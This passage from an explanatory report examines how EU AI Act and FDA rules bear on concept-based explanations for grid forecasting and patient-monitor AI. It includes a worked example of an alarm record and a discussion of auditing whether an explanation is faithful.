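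The log also needs to include forecasts that the operator left unchanged. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong forecast, and a record of adjustments alone would omit every such case. For a concept-based forecaster, the log should store the concepts shown to the operator and any that the operator corrected. Analysts could then count how often operators noticed a wrong concept, and how often they accepted a bad forecast whose concepts were all correct.

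A grid company could test whether the concepts help by showing them on a randomly chosen half of days and hiding them on the rest. One control room would need a long time to produce a clear answer. If a concept were wrong on one day in ten, a year would include about 36 such days, and operators would see the concepts on only about 18 of them. Several control rooms could pool their results, or operators could work through past days from another region, where they would not remember the outcome.

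## Legal duties and records for accountability

A grid company can use a log of adjusted forecasts to check whether its operators improve on the model. After a blackout or an avoidable death, investigators need records to establish the model's output, what the person knew and did, and who is accountable for the result. EU and US rules cover parts of this, although the main EU duties do not apply yet. None of the rules described here requires concept-based explanations.

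### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals and grid companies, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for each system must state how accurate it is and what could reduce that accuracy. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. The article doesn't specify a method, so a provider could offer concepts, heatmaps or something else.

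Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. An overseer who is aware of the bias can still miss errors, and the article doesn't set a share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses how difficult the awareness requirement will be to enforce.

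Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, but it need not describe how the model computed its output. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and excludes critical infrastructure. It therefore doesn't apply to safety components in electricity supply, or to a patient monitor that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Other EU law may give patients a right to an explanation.

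### Which systems count, and from when

An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover this route to high-risk classification.

In electricity supply, only safety components are high-risk. In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

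Most demand forecasting systems are probably not high-risk by this standard. The Commission excludes demand forecasting in draft examples on its page *Critical Infrastructure*, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, for instance over 15-minute intervals, although it accepts that errors in these forecasts could affect grid stability.

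The Commission counts anomaly detectors as high-risk if they support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if they flag anomalies for an operator to check. Many control-room alarms would fit both descriptions, which makes anomaly detectors harder to classify.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties:

| | Medical device | Safety component in electricity supply |
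|---|---|---|
| Transparency, oversight and logging apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | No | No |

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, as originally planned. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right granted by Article 86 before then.

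Even after these dates, many systems will be exempt. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a monitor in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new duties, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will relax the Act's requirements, including those on transparency and oversight, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. These products could include medical devices.

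### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that supports medical decisions as a device, unless the software meets four criteria from a 2016 law. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as an ECG machine.
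2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, a recorded diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It gives health professionals recommendations without replacing their judgement.
4. It enables them to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is close to what verification means in research on explanations. However, software that analyses an ECG fails the first criterion, no matter how good its explanations are. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, which covers most time series in medicine. Five successive intervals between heartbeats count as a pattern, as do hourly oxygen and heart rate readings from a patient's record. But software that uses a lung patient's average daily step count to suggest follow-up options can meet all four criteria.

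Under this distinction, the first stage of a concept bottleneck model, which estimates "atrial fibrillation" from a trace, is a device. A separate program that lists treatment options based on a diagnosis already in the patient's notes might not be a device, even though it could do the same calculation as the model's second stage. But software that uses reported ST-segment changes and blood tests to identify a possible heart attack is still a device, partly because the decision is urgent.

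The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that earlier guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, and that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

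For less urgent uses, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the algorithm and its validation in plain language, flag missing or corrupted data, and make clear how the logic applied to the patient. In one example, software for follow-up after a mammogram fails the test partly because clinicians can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendation. Concepts could supply that information, but the FDA allows any approach that makes independent review possible. The test determines only whether software is exempt from regulation as a device, so it doesn't specify what kind of explanation an ECG monitor, which is a device in any case, should provide.

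### A record of one alarm

Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that providers and deployers can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The article specifies the minimum contents of these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a manufacturer of patient monitors will have to decide what to log.

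*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from how people and AI work together. Unclear roles and poor oversight leave little trace in such logs. The law firm DLA Piper similarly advises companies to record and analyse overrides.

A usable record for a concept-based model would combine both kinds of information. Suppose a monitor predicts dangerous arrhythmias from named concepts and a small side channel, and raises an alarm at 2.14 am. The patient has a bundle branch block that nobody has noticed. The record might contain these entries, along with the definitions and values of the model's other concepts:

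| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model 4.2, concept vocabulary 7 |
| Signal segment | Lead II, 2:13:20 to 2:13:50, with the raw trace |
| Output | Risk 0.72 (alarm threshold 0.60) |
| Concept definition | "Prolonged QT": median interval, corrected for heart rate, above 500 milliseconds |
| Concept value | 0.94 |
| Side channel | Risk would be 0.48 with the channel at its training average |
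| Display | Risk score and "prolonged QT", without the side-channel figure |
| First response | 2.17 am: doctor measures 520 milliseconds, accepts the alarm and stops an antibiotic that can lengthen the interval |
| Override | 7.40 am: cardiologist finds the block, changes "prolonged QT" to absent and rejects the alarm; risk falls to 0.41 |
| Outcome | No arrhythmia in the next 24 hours |

An ordinary system log would show that the monitor raised an alarm, and perhaps that the doctor accepted it. An investigator with the fuller record can also work out that the model read the trace correctly, because 520 milliseconds is above the limit in the written definition, and that the definition was at fault, because it did not allow for the wide QRS complex that a block produces. The cardiologist's correction was medically sensible but contradicted the definition, which should prompt the manufacturer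 to revise the definition.

The side-channel entry shows that the alarm would not have sounded without unnamed information that the display did not show. The doctor checked the only reason available and found it true. But the doctor could still have noticed the wide complex, so the record does not place all the responsibility on the manufacturer. It gives investigators the facts they need to divide responsibility, but how they divide it depends on the law and the hospital's rules.

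The absence of an arrhythmia doesn't prove that the alarm was false, because stopping the antibiotic may have prevented one. The cardiologist's finding is better evidence. The side-channel figure depends on the value chosen to replace the channel, so the record should state that value, as it does here. The manufacturer must keep model 4.2 after releasing its successor, or nobody will be able to recalculate the figures.

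A system that creates records only when an alarm sounds will miss the cases in which the alarm should have sounded but didn't. Hospitals therefore also need to store some of the model's outputs from periods without alarms.

### When the record blames the wrong person

One objection to concept-based records is that an unfaithful explanation produces a false record. Without the side-channel entry, the record of the 2.14 alarm would suggest that the monitor detected a prolonged QT interval and that a doctor confirmed this and agreed with the alarm. If the patient's infection then worsened because the doctor had stopped the antibiotic, the manufacturer could argue that a qualified person had verified the model's reasoning, even though the doctor had never seen part of it. If the monitor had displayed no explanation, the record would at least have shown that the doctor didn't know why the alarm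 had sounded.

The objection is strong, because people can accept a wrong output more readily when its stated reason is true. The law may not correct this. Laux and Ruschemeier find that the AI Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A record that contains only the doctor's decision has a similar gap. It should also show the circumstances, for example that the doctor was dealing with six other alarms at 2.17 am.

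The FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions also supports the objection. If clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation, a hospital should not treat their acceptance of an alarm as proof of review. The monitor could instead let clinicians choose between "checked the trace and agree" and "acted without time to check". They would need assurance that the second option won't be held against them, or they will choose the first.

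Defenders of concept-based records can reply that written definitions can at least be audited. Suppose a hospital takes 200 stored alarms with "prolonged QT" as the recorded reason and remeasures the intervals. If 190 are above 500 milliseconds, the recorded reason was true of the signal in 95 per cent of cases. The hospital couldn't run this check on a heatmap, because there is no stated property to measure. It also couldn't check a concept discovered from data and labelled "shock" by a language model until someone wrote down how to measure it.

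But the doctor's confirmation was also correct by the written definition, so auditors would not find the problem with the 2.14 alarm from this audit alone. They would also have to rerun the model with the side channel set to its average. If 60 of the 200 alarms then fell below the threshold, the named concepts alone were not enough to trigger 30 per cent of the alarms, even though the stated reason was nearly always true.

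The reply therefore succeeds only in part. A hospital can carry out the first audit with its own traces and a ruler, but it needs access to the model for the second, which tests whether the explanations were faithful. Unless the purchase contract provides for that access, only the manufacturer, which has an interest in the result, can carry out the second audit.
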